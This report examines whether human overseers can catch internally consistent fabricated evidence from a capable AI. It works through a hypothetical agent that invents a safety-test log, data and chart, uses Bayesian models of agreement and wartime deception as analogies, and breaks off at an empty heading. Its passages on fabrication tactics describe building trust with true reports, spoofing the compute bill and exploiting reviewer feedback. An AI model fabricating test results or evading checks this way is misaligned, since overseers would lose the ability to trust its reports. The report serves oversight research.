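# Can human overseers detect internally consistent fabricated evidence from a capable AI?

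## The question and the terms it needs

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, checks what an AI system has done and decides whether to accept it. Other AI systems may help. Overseers usually read logs, test results, data, citations and explanations instead of watching the work itself, and the AI under review often produced this evidence too. This arrangement is safe enough if false evidence tends to contain contradictions or other signs that people can spot. It is much less clear whether people can still detect false evidence when the AI is capable and the evidence contains no contradictions.

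In a hypothetical case, a laboratory asks an AI research agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, to test whether a new model refuses dangerous requests. The agent never runs the test but reports that the model passed. It invents a log of 400 test runs, a data file with 400 rows, a chart showing that the model refused 99 per cent of the requests, and a page explaining the four requests that the model supposedly answered. The overseer counts 396 refusals in the data file, which matches the chart. The four failures have the same row numbers in the log and in the explanation, and the timestamps are consistent.

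Each item is *fabricated evidence*, which is material that a person or system made or altered to make a false claim look supported. The false claim here is that the test took place. The new model may be safe, but nobody has tested it. If the agent had sent all 400 requests and a bug in its scoring script had counted some answers as refusals, the data file would contain an honest error, not a fabrication. The four items are also *internally consistent*, which means only that no two of them contradict each other. Both true and false items can be consistent in this sense.

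An *evidence channel* is a route by which information reaches the person judging, such as a sensor, a document, a witness or a log. The four channels that may seem to the overseer to agree are all *controlled channels*, meaning that the agent can write or alter their contents. An *independent channel* is one that the agent cannot write to and whose errors are unrelated to those of the other channels. The bill from the company that rents out the computers might qualify if the agent has no access to the billing system, because 400 test runs use billable computing time. A colleague's summary written from the agent's log would not qualify, because the agent determined its contents through the log, even without touching the summary.

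### Contradictions, false evidence and deceptive sources

Comparing the four files with one another is a form of *inconsistency-hunting*, which means looking for contradictions between items of evidence, or between the evidence and a hypothesis, to expose a falsehood. A person who is good at this may not be good at spotting false evidence and dishonest sources, because those are separate tasks.

Suppose the log had listed 398 runs and the data file 400. Anyone who counted both would notice the contradiction, even without knowing anything about the test. But it would not prove much, because two runs may have crashed and started again under new numbers, as happens in real experiments. If so, an overseer who accused the agent of making up the data would have raised a *false alarm*, which means judging genuine evidence to be fabricated.

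An overseer can notice that evidence is false only by comparing it with the world. The overseer could send twenty of the requests to the new model and compare its answers with the transcripts in the log, or check the computing bill. These checks can work even if the agent's files agree perfectly with one another, but they don't show why the evidence is false.

A deceptive source may supply only true items. The agent could run the test thirty times with slightly different settings and hand over the one run in which the model passed. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a small game that allows this kind of deception in *AI safety via debate*. Two players reveal single pixels of a hidden image to a judge. They cannot lie about a pixel, but a dishonest player can choose pixels that mislead. A source can also supply false items without deception. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in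 *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people say are best. Such a system could invent a test log without intending to deceive anyone, and the overseer would be just as misled.

### Why people rely on evidence that the AI supplies

The overseer could avoid the problem by running the test in person, but people often don't, mainly because there is too much to check. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it was merging as of May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code overstate the gain in useful work, but they are a fair measure of how much there is to review. Claude also runs experiments at the company,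 which leaves people to choose, among other things, "which results to trust".

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite a later figure from the same company. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. This means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. They note that a person can give this approval without understanding the work. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world".

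The overseer's skill matters too. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a judge who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Such a judge will probably look at the results of the AI's own run, which are more evidence from the AI. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm overseers long before the output passes expert understanding. The refusal test fits their view, since a competent researcher could check everything in it in an afternoon.

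The agent's page of explanation is a poor substitute for that afternoon. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) stress that an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer.

### Scalable oversight and its main methods

Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. Bodkin and colleagues give two definitions of it. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training AI, where the limit is mostly time. Samuel Bowman and colleagues focused on ability in 2022, defining it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. According to UK AISI, the proposed methods aim to reduce hard problems to easier ones on which people can rely on their own judgment.

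*Recursive oversight* does this by splitting hard work into smaller questions, often with AI help, until a person can judge each one. "Did the new model pass?" becomes "Did the agent send all 400 requests?" and "Did it score the answers correctly?", and eventually "Is the answer in row 217 a refusal?", which anyone can decide by reading that row. In iterated amplification, one version of this method, a person combines the small answers into an answer to the original question, and developers train the AI on the result so that it can help with harder questions later. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes a more general process in which developers start with an imperfect signal of quality, such as a human rater's approval, train AI assistants on it, use those assistants to build a better signal, and repeat.

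In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides in short, alternating statements until a judge picks a winner. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method, use prime numbers to show how it can narrow a dispute. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and Bob thinks she is lying. Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves is also false. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The same procedure would narrow a dispute over "396 refusals in 400" to one row of the data file in about nine steps. But while the judge can check a prime with arithmetic, the judge of the refusal test has only row 217 and the matching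 log entry, both written by the agent.

In *consultancy*, a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, to a judge who may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline to compare with debate. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, and the overseer with the four files is in that position too.

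### The hope and the worry

This report examines the hope that lies are harder to keep consistent than truths. The idea goes back to Irving and Askell, who hypothesised that the best strategy in a debate is to give true and useful answers. If they are right, a misleading debater will lose to an honest one because "the honest points would appear more consistent to the judge". The judge would check the arguments against each other and against whatever facts a person can verify.

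This claim builds on an older one from Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Refutation needs an opponent who knows better, whereas the consistency version depends more on what a careful judge can see in the two stories. Michael and colleagues point out that if the older claim holds and judges always vote against a debater caught lying, a debater who plays optimally never lies. Irving and colleagues also say that amplification, in its basic form, rests on a similar assumption, that lying is harder than questioning a lie.

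One of Irving and Askell's examples makes the hope look reasonable. Two debaters see a photograph of a dog, and the judge does not. The liar calls it a cat and marks a pointy ear. The honest debater replies that part of the head should then be next to the ear, but there is brick there instead. The liar says the ear sticks out from behind the bricks. The honest debater answers that there should then be an edge where the ear meets the brick, and since there is none, the liar resigns. Each answer commits the liar to more invented details, which all have to fit a photograph the liar did not make. Each debater may also show the judge one real pixel, which is the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie.

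That example depends heavily on the photograph, but in the refusal test the agent produced the equivalent of the photograph itself. The opposing worry is that a single author of all the evidence can make it agree. The agent can invent the data file first and then compute the chart, the log entries and the list of failures from it, so the items agree for almost the same reason that genuine ones would. If the overseer asks for the full transcript behind row 217, the agent can write one to match.

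Both of the papers behind the hope raise a version of this worry. Irving and colleagues wrote that two debaters rewarded jointly for honesty might collude and "make statements that sound consistent but are both lies", so the game has to stay adversarial. Irving and Askell say that the judge must be able to check some of the facts. They give the example of a debate about a coin flip that both debaters saw and the judge did not, where no argument can help the judge.

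Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. In their example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule with J requirements by picking one requirement at random and checking it against fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check will find it with a probability of at least 1/J. This guarantee depends on the records being fixed. Comparing a random row of the agent's data file with the agent's own log has no chance of exposing a consistent fabrication, even if repeated 400 times.

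The dispute can also be stated in terms of a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the hope is right, the four files are much more likely to agree when they record a real test than when the agent made them up. If the worry is right, they are about equally likely to agree either way, and the ratio is close to one.

### How far the comparison with intelligence work holds

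Intelligence analysts dealt with deception long before anyone had to oversee an AI, because an adversary may have planted any of the reports, intercepts and informants they work from. Some use *structured analytic techniques*, which are written step-by-step procedures meant to reduce bias in weighing evidence. One of these, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, is a systematic form of inconsistency-hunting. It scores each item of evidence against every hypothesis and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Intelligence services also use a rule of thumb called Jones's Lemma, which holds that deception gets harder as the target gains channels of information, unless the deceiver controls those too.

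The likeness to AI oversight is closest when the deceiver is an insider. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, compares an AI inside an intelligence agency with Kim Philby, the British officer who ran his service's anti-Soviet section while spying for Moscow and so helped shape what his colleagues believed about the Soviet Union. She excludes ordinary mistakes from the comparison, which applies once a system has trusted access, some discretion, and enough influence to shape what the institution sees. The agent in the refusal test had all three because it was supposed to run the test, keep the records and write the report.

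The likeness fails on speed and volume. People need extra time to make up a plausible lie, and Irving and Askell list that delay among the human "tells" that would not carry over to an AI. The agent could answer a question about row 217 in seconds. Analysts may also be able to spend weeks on one suspicious report, whereas Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describing a stage of AI adoption in which "hundreds to thousands of agents run" and people look only at the exceptions.

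An intelligence service that doubts one informant can look for another who has never met the first, but an overseer who asks a second AI may be asking another copy of the same model. Bodkin and colleagues quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, as saying that staff have little choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read the output of another. Even if the second copy cannot touch the first one's files, it is not an independent channel, because the two share their training and probably their blind spots. Anthropic raises the worse possibility that a monitoring AI and the AI it watches will collude.

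The overseer's one large advantage over the spy-catcher is the power to inspect the system and run it again. As Graves notes, people can pause a model, copy it, probe its internal workings and test it at scale, which no intelligence service can do to an officer. The overseer could restart the agent fifty times from the same point and see how often it actually runs the test. Anthropic considers readings of a model's internal activity promising partly because the model has difficulty controlling them. The reasoning a model writes out as it works is less reliable. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has warned that monitoring it, one of the main ways AI companies look for misbehaviour, is becoming less effective (Fortune, 2026). Reruns are also expensive. A laboratory that repeats every experiment gains little from delegating them, so the overseer has to choose which ones to repeat, and may well base that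 choice on evidence the agent supplied.

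## When agreement between sources is evidence

The overseer of the refusal test has four files that agree and must decide how strongly their agreement supports the claim that the test took place. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, multiplies the prior odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the overseer starts with even odds that the test took place, then sees evidence that is four times as probable if it did as if it didn't. The odds become four to one, which is a probability of 80 per cent.

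People often go wrong by looking only at how well the evidence fits the claim. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally retell an example in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, in which analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. Krypton fits a nuclear enrichment programme, so the analysts conclude that the country probably has one. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and an oil-rich country might well have the gas anyway. Likewise, the four files fit a real test perfectly, but the overseer still has to ask how often they would agree without a real test.

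### Independent reports and copied ones

Suppose an honest report is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. One report in favour then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is 4. If the reports are independent, their ratios multiply, so two reports in favour give 16 and five give 4⁵, or 1,024.

Agreement is strong evidence almost entirely because honest reports are rarely all wrong together. Five reports will all support the claim about 33 per cent of the time if it is true, but only about once in 3,000 times if it is false.

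Sources that copy from one another can agree on a false claim without any coincidence. If four colleagues each summarize the same report, their summaries will match it whether it is right or wrong. Each summary therefore has a likelihood ratio of one, and the five documents together have a ratio of 4, the same as the report alone. This can happen without dishonesty, and such circular reporting misled analysts about Iraq's weapons. If a single author would have written the same five documents whether or not the claim was true, their combined ratio is one, and they provide no evidence for the claim.

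### A small chance of one fabricator

Overseers seldom know which of these situations they are in. Suppose that nobody fabricates anything when the claim is true. When it is false, there is a 5 per cent chance that one fabricator controls every channel and makes all the reports support it. Otherwise the reports are honest and independent. All *n* reports then support a true claim with probability 0.8ⁿ, and a false one with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second:

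0.8ⁿ / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ)

| Reports, all in favour | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio with a 5 per cent chance of a fabricator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 64 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 256 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 2.1 |

The first few reports help because they make honest error unlikely. By the third report, little chance of honest error remains to be ruled out. If the claim is false and all three reports support it, the chance that a fabricator wrote them is already 87 per cent. The denominator can never fall below 0.05, however many reports arrive.

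The top of the ratio keeps shrinking, though, because honest reports are sometimes wrong. Of ten honest reports on a true claim, about two should be wrong, and all ten will support the claim only 11 per cent of the time. The fabricator's reports always agree. After three supporting reports, the probability that a fourth will also support the claim is 80 per cent if the claim is true and 89 per cent if it is false, so a fourth supporting report slightly weakens the case. From the fourteenth report onwards, the ratio is below one, and unanimous support counts against the claim.

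Distrusting perfect agreement works only against a clumsy fabricator. A more careful one can include some unfavourable results, as the agent in the refusal test did when it reported four failures in 400. Suppose there are ten reports, eight in favour and two against. If fabricators always make everything agree, the two dissents rule out fabrication and the ratio is above 4,300. If the fabricator plants as many dissents as honest reports of a true claim would contain, the ratio is just under 20. More reports of that kind cannot raise it above 20, which is one divided by 0.05.

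A supporting report from a channel the overseer knows to be independent multiplies the ratio by four, whatever the fabricator has done elsewhere. It would raise the ratio after three reports from 8.9 to about 36, and the ratio after ten from 2.1 to nearly 9. If the independent report contradicted the claim, it would cut the 8.9 to 2.2. One suspect report and one independent report together give a ratio of 13, which is more than any number of unanimous suspect reports can reach in this example.

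### Unanimous witnesses

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found a similar rise and fall in police line-ups. They took their error rates from an experiment in which people who watched a simulated crime identified a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time. They assumed that mistaken witnesses choose at random among six people, which means that about 13 per cent of all witnesses would pick an innocent suspect. Gunn and colleagues also included a 1 per cent chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, in which case 90 per cent of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not.

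If the odds of guilt start even, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous identifications, never reaching 95 per cent, and falls to about 52 per cent after thirteen. Even if the police bias only one line-up in 10,000, the probability peaks after five identifications, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

In Gunn and colleagues' line-ups, bias is equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so discovering it is no evidence about guilt, and the probability of guilt returns to its initial 50 per cent. In the fabricator example, the fabricator appears only when the claim is false, so the probability that the claim is true can fall well below its starting point. Gunn and colleagues also describe a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, but some potteries' methods would spoil the test. If 80 per cent of the pots from those potteries are British,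 a long run of positive results leaves the probability of British origin at 80 per cent.

They also describe a more hopeful case, in which the test still works slightly better than chance on the spoiled pots. Confidence then dips before climbing back towards certainty as results accumulate. A deceiver with only partial control of a channel may therefore lose in the long run, but the overseer would need many reports and a fairly accurate idea of how the deceiver's control works.

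The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues show that this rule makes statistical sense, although they chose the bias in their model arbitrarily and concede that judges who talk to each other are not independent. The rule would have protected defendants much better from a shared prejudice than from a conspiracy, since conspirators would only need one judge to vote for acquittal.

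Their cryptography example does include an adversary, who may supply a non-prime number to a program that needs primes. Each round of the standard Rabin–Miller test catches such a number at least three times in four, so *k* rounds miss it with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. Cryptographers want a risk of about 2⁻¹²⁸, which should take 64 rounds. But a stray cosmic ray can flip one bit of the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues estimated the chance of this over a month at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. If *p* is that chance, the risk of accepting a non-prime is *p* + (1 − *p*) × 4⁻ᵏ, which has the same form as the denominator of the fabricator fraction. Extra rounds never bring the risk below *p*, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the target. Error-correcting memory does help, because it lowers *p*.

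### Sources that may be lying

A liar knows the truth and reports the opposite, whereas a biased line-up pushes witnesses towards the suspect whether or not he is guilty. *Deception in evidential reasoning* (Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado, 2019) models liars with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which, with probabilities attached. In its example, two police inspectors report on whether a suspect is a mob hitman. There is a 10 per cent chance that he is, and a separate 10 per cent chance that both inspectors are in league with the mob. Honest inspectors are right 95 per cent of the time, while corrupt ones know the answer and always lie.

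If corruption were impossible and both inspectors named the suspect, the probability that he was the hitman would rise from 10 to 98 per cent. With the 10 per cent chance of corruption, it rises only to 47 per cent, and the probability of corruption rises to 52 per cent. The accusation was improbable beforehand, so lying is a serious alternative explanation. If both inspectors clear the suspect, as expected, the probability of corruption falls to about 1 per cent.

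If an independent witness who is right 80 per cent of the time supports the accusation, the probability that the suspect is the hitman rises to 78 per cent and the probability of corruption drops to 22 per cent. If the witness contradicts it, the probability that the suspect is the hitman is 18 per cent and the probability of corruption is 80 per cent. As one explanation of the inspectors' reports becomes more probable, the other becomes less so, an effect statisticians call *explaining away*.

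Pilditch and colleagues gave this problem to 180 people online. When the two inspectors had agreed and nobody else had reported, the share of people who correctly said whether a probability should go up, go down or stay the same ranged from 3 to 43 per cent across groups and questions. Guessing would give 33 per cent. People grew more suspicious of inspectors who said the expected thing, when they should have grown less suspicious. Other participants saw the inspectors contradict each other, which two perfect liars could not do, and still put the chance of corruption at 25 per cent on average. Once the independent witnesses had reported, between 56 and 90 per cent of people got the direction right.

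The participants were members of the public who spent about nine minutes on the task, and the liars were unusually simple. Pilditch and colleagues left liars who sometimes tell the truth to protect a longer deception for later work, though that case seems more relevant to a capable AI. Still, participants reasoned worst when they had only the suspect sources, as the overseer does with the four files.

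Analysts can also use the absence of expected evidence. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, found that Bayesian networks performed better when they included this negative evidence. In the refusal test, an example would be a bill with no charge for computing time.

### The dispute over coherence and truth

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a set of beliefs or reports fitting together is a reason to think it true. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together and do not need a foundation of truths known for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, who is a party to the dispute, sets out two old objections. A system of beliefs might be perfectly coherent and have no contact with reality. And for any coherent system there may be another,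 just as coherent, that contradicts it, as when the agent could have written four equally consistent files in which the model failed.

The modern debate began with C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 imagined several unreliable witnesses independently telling the same story. Each report may be weak evidence alone, but false witnesses have so many stories to choose from that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". Lewis required that the witnesses be independent and that each have some credibility alone, however slight.

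*Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) works through a model of Olsson's that shows how much agreement between witnesses can raise a probability, even when the witnesses are unlikely to be reliable. Jones and Smith each name a culprit. Either both are completely reliable or both name people at random. Suppose there are ten suspects and a 5 per cent chance that the witnesses are reliable. When Jones names Forbes, the probability that Forbes did it rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent. When Smith names Forbes too, it rises to 41 per cent.

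Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that Lewis's requirement was too strong. If the witnesses are really independent, "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", because truth-telling will eventually be the only available explanation of their agreement. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that this is wrong under the standard definitions, and Olsson proved it more generally in 2002. A report with no credibility has a likelihood ratio of one, so combining any number of independent reports of this kind leaves the probability unchanged. If Jones and Smith are certainly naming people at random, the probability that it was Forbes stays at 10 per cent even when they both name him.

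The arguments so far support Lewis's view that coherence can at least amplify credibility that is already there. But Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that even when both of Lewis's conditions hold, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann found two sets of three statements, one of which is more probable if the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other if they are more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less probable at some level of reliability.

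The same reversal happens in the Forbes case. One popular measure, Tomoji Shogenji's, gives a higher score to agreement on one suspect out of ten than on one out of two, because that coincidence is more striking. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the witnesses are reliable, the probability that they have named the right person is 41 per cent with ten suspects and 55 per cent with two. If the chance is 50 per cent, the probability is 92 per cent with ten suspects and 83 per cent with two. The ranking therefore depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable, which nobody can learn from what they said.

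Coherence still has some value as evidence despite these theorems. Bovens and Hartmann themselves, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, describe it as raising confidence when the sources are independent and partly reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually the more probable one, on almost every established measure of coherence. Incoherence remains a good reason to think again, so looking for contradictions can be worthwhile even where their absence proves little.

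Huemer later concluded, in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, that his own proof had not refuted coherentism. He explains that independence was required to exclude a witness who simply copies another, and that a weaker condition is enough. Once the first witness has asserted the claim, the second must be more likely to agree if it is true than if it is false. Under this condition, coherence can create support that neither report has alone, given a suitable definition of a report having no support. In the fabricator example, the second and third reports meet the condition. The fourth does not, because its probability of agreeing is 80 per cent if the claim is true and 89 per cent if it is false, so the ratio starts to fall there.

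Huemer also holds that coherence depends on more than what the reports say. Two witnesses who each assert something once give more support than one witness who asserts it twice, although the content is the same. This is a sensible defence of coherentism, but it doesn't help the overseer much, because the value of agreement then depends on who produced the reports, and the overseer cannot learn that by reading the files more carefully.

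Other replies have the same difficulty when the evidence may be fabricated. Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the result against BonJour does not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Two strangers who both mention a thief's odd green hat are more convincing than two who only say there was a thief. But the refusal-test files agree on row numbers and timestamps, which the agent could invent with almost no effort.

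Poston argues that coherence can turn items that looked irrelevant into evidence. He once saw a strange shadow in his son's room, later heard the toddler say something like "snake", and a few days after that heard his daughter say it in play. None of these alone made him suspect a snake, but together they led him to search the room, where he found one. Some critics reply that each clue would have very slightly raised a perfect reasoner's suspicion. Either way, the three clues would have fitted together just as well if someone had staged them.

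Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, offer a new measure of coherence that they say tracks truth better than rival measures. They conclude that coherence is probably the best available guide when more direct evidence is lacking. That may be right for honest sources, but an overseer who suspects the source would do better to get more direct evidence.

### The missing probability

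The worked example assumes a 5 per cent chance of a fabricator, and the answer depends heavily on that assumption. If the chance is 1 per cent, the likelihood ratio peaks at 35, with four reports. If it is 20 per cent, the ratio peaks at 2.8, with two reports. Bayes' rule gives no reason to prefer one starting figure over another.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes showed how a calculation can mislead when it leaves out the probability of other explanations. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of his textbook *Probability Theory*, he discusses an experiment in which Gloria Stewart reportedly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. Chance alone would give about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. If chance and telepathy are the only explanations considered, and telepathy is not extremely improbable to begin with, the calculated probability of telepathy is a decimal starting with more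 than a hundred nines.

Jaynes then added explanations he grouped as "deception", including careless records, selective reporting, a hidden mirror and outright fraud. Each could have produced the score about as easily as telepathy, so the score is not evidence for telepathy over any of them. The choice between them depends on how probable each was beforehand, and Jaynes thought each kind of deception likelier than telepathy. An even more astonishing score would have strengthened his belief in deception.

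This reasoning can also count against honest people. Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst developed a signal-analysis method that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, and at first nobody believed them. They won people over partly by giving away the software, so that doubters could try it on data they chose themselves. An honest agent in the refusal test is in a similar position. More files will not make its case much stronger, but the overseer could still check by sending twenty of the requests to the new model.

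An overseer therefore has to estimate the probability of control from something other than the evidence under review. Gunn and colleagues could base their figure for flipped bits on Google's records of memory errors. They had no such records for line-ups, and suspected that the bias rates below 1 per cent in their model were too optimistic. An overseer can learn something from which files the agent can write to and how often similar systems have fabricated evidence. Access is easier to establish, though the tests in an AI safety assessment may share a flaw that makes them all wrong even if nobody fabricated anything. Past frequency is harder to establish because people can count only the fabrications they catch, and consistent ones are the most likely to escape detection. If an overseer has checked a thousand reports for contradictions and found none, the agent may be honest or its fabrications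 may be consistent.

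## Wartime deceptions that controlled many channels

Overseers of AI lack a good record of fabrications that worked, but historians of the Second World War have one. British officials wrote detailed accounts of their successful deceptions, and the Allies were reading German messages during them. The plan that protected the Normandy landings of June 1944 is among the best documented. Britain controlled nearly every channel through which Germany could learn about the armies gathering in England, and used those channels to tell one false story about where the armies would land.

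### Spies under British control

MI5, Britain's security service, caught many of the spies Germany sent during the war and persuaded a number of them to keep reporting under British direction, an arrangement officials called the Double-Cross System. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, a secret report written at the end of the war, the Oxford don Masterman claimed that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". His claim seems to have been close to the truth. By 1944 Germany had no spies in Britain outside British control.

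The most valuable double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spanish volunteer codenamed Garbo. He told the Germans that he had recruited 27 sub-agents across Britain, all of whom he had made up. According to the South China Morning Post's *UK files reveal how greatest wartime double agent tricked Nazis*, the Germans never found out and awarded him the Iron Cross. Two other agents who mattered for the Normandy landings were Roman Czerniawski, a Polish officer whom the Germans had captured in France and sent to Britain to spy, and Dušan Popov, a Yugoslav lawyer.

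MI5 decided what all of them wrote, so their agreement was worth as little as it is in the fabricator example. But a German officer who compared their reports would have found what looked like dozens of independent witnesses, of several nationalities and in different parts of the country, describing the same army.

The Germans would not have relied on these agents if their reports had usually been wrong, so most of what the agents sent was true. Dudley Clarke, the officer who had pioneered the use of imaginary army units in Cairo, taught that a deception works better the more real information it contains. MI5 even let Garbo warn the Germans of the Normandy landings shortly before they began, when, according to Thames & Hudson's *Garbo MI5's most extraordinary double agent*, the warning could make no military difference. The German radio operator did not come on the air until after the landings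 had started. Garbo rewrote the message and berated German military intelligence for its inefficiency, and so kept the credit for a true warning that the Germans could not use.

A record like his helps to rule out a careless spy, who would have made mistakes in reports that the Germans could check. It does much less to rule out a deceiver who is willing to wait. A spy saving one lie for June 1944 would send the same true reports until then as an honest spy, so an accurate record is almost as likely from one as from the other. An overseer who has verified an AI agent's last 200 test reports is in much the same position if the agent can tell which tests are important.

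### The story of the second invasion

General Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the landing forces, had 37 divisions, and the Germans had about 60 formations. He needed the Germans to keep their reserves away from Normandy for weeks after the landings. The Allies could not hide the preparations in southern England, and northern France was the obvious place to invade. In Operation Fortitude, they therefore let the Germans expect an invasion but misled them about its main target. The southern half of the plan suggested an attack on the Pas-de-Calais, the region nearest to England, and the northern half suggested one on Norway.

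The first version of the southern plan contained a contradiction that the Germans would soon have noticed. It assigned ten divisions to the imaginary attack on Calais. Six of them did not exist, and the other four belonged to two real corps due to land in Normandy, where the Germans would meet them. David Strangeways, the head of Montgomery's deception staff, also doubted that anyone would believe Montgomery could manage two invasions at once. In February 1944 he tore up a copy of the plan in front of its planners and said he would rewrite it.

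Strangeways built his version around the First United States Army Group, an administrative headquarters that had never commanded an operation. The Germans already knew about it from radio intercepts. On paper it now commanded both real and invented formations in south-east England. The Allies put General George Patton in charge because the Germans thought highly of him. The new story was that Normandy would be a diversion and Patton's army group would attack Calais some weeks later, once the German reserves had moved.

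This was a much better lie than the first one, mainly because the real invasion could not refute it. The Germans should have expected a landing in Normandy whether the main attack was going there or to Calais. The landing was the largest piece of genuine evidence they received all summer, but its likelihood ratio was near one, so under Analysis of Competing Hypotheses it would have counted against neither account.

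The planners then divided the evidence among several channels:

- Double agents, and for a time diplomats, leaked the story in fragments.
- Radio operators simulated the traffic of troops moving across southern England.
- Work parties put up temporary buildings and dummy landing craft made of wood and canvas, and lit the sites at night. Patton visited many of them with a photographer.
- Aircraft bombed the beaches near Calais and the railways behind them, as they would have done before a real landing there.

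The bombing shows how a deceiver can influence a channel without writing to it. German officers inspected their own damaged radar stations, and no British agent could alter what they saw. But R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked on scientific intelligence at the British Air Ministry, insisted that the Allies attack two radar stations outside the invasion area for every one they attacked inside it. The damage reports were therefore accurate but misleading. An AI agent could influence the computing bill in the refusal test in a similar way, by running 400 meaningless jobs so that the bill showed about the right charge. The bill is independent only as long as the agent does not know or care that the overseer will look at it.

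### Letting the Germans work it out

The agents reported small details, such as the badges on soldiers' uniforms and the markings on vehicles, which German analysts used to work out which divisions were where. No agent handed over a supposed plan for invading Calais, because the planners thought such a top-secret document would look too much like a plant. Reports from the central south coast were largely accurate. Those from the south-west mentioned few troops, although many units were waiting there for the real invasion, and those from the south-east described forces that were mostly imaginary. Anyone who plotted these reports on a map would conclude that most of the Allied army was opposite Calais.

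An analyst who had pieced that map together from badges could reasonably feel that the conclusion was their own and did not depend on trusting any one spy. The overseer of the refusal test may feel the same after correctly counting 396 refusals in the data file, even though the agent chose what the file contained.

The Allies could also learn what the Germans believed by deciphering enemy messages. On 1 June 1944, codebreakers deciphered a report by Hiroshi Ōshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, of a recent talk with Hitler. Hitler expected diversions in Norway, Denmark, south-western France and on the French Mediterranean coast, and then a full attack across the Strait of Dover. Messages like this showed the deceivers which parts of their story the Germans believed. They gave up leaking through diplomats, for example, because it was unreliable. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in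 *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a collection of essays written for the CIA, identify such feedback as a key element of successful deception. An AI agent that can see which of its reports reviewers question, and which they approve at once, gets some of the same benefit.

Hitler's list of diversions also suggests that the Germans were never completely sure. Daniel and Herbig distinguish deceptions that confuse a target about what to believe from those that make the target confident of one wrong answer. They place the southern half of Fortitude about three-quarters of the way towards the second kind, since most German commanders expected a landing at Calais but still kept forces along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. The Allies needed only to delay the Germans, so uncertainty was enough. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, a study of surprise and deception in twentieth-century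 warfare, counted 19 German divisions that waited near Calais until 66 days after the landings. A deceptive agent likewise succeeds if an overseer doubts a test report but approves it anyway because the doubts don't point to a specific problem.

### Contradictions after the landings

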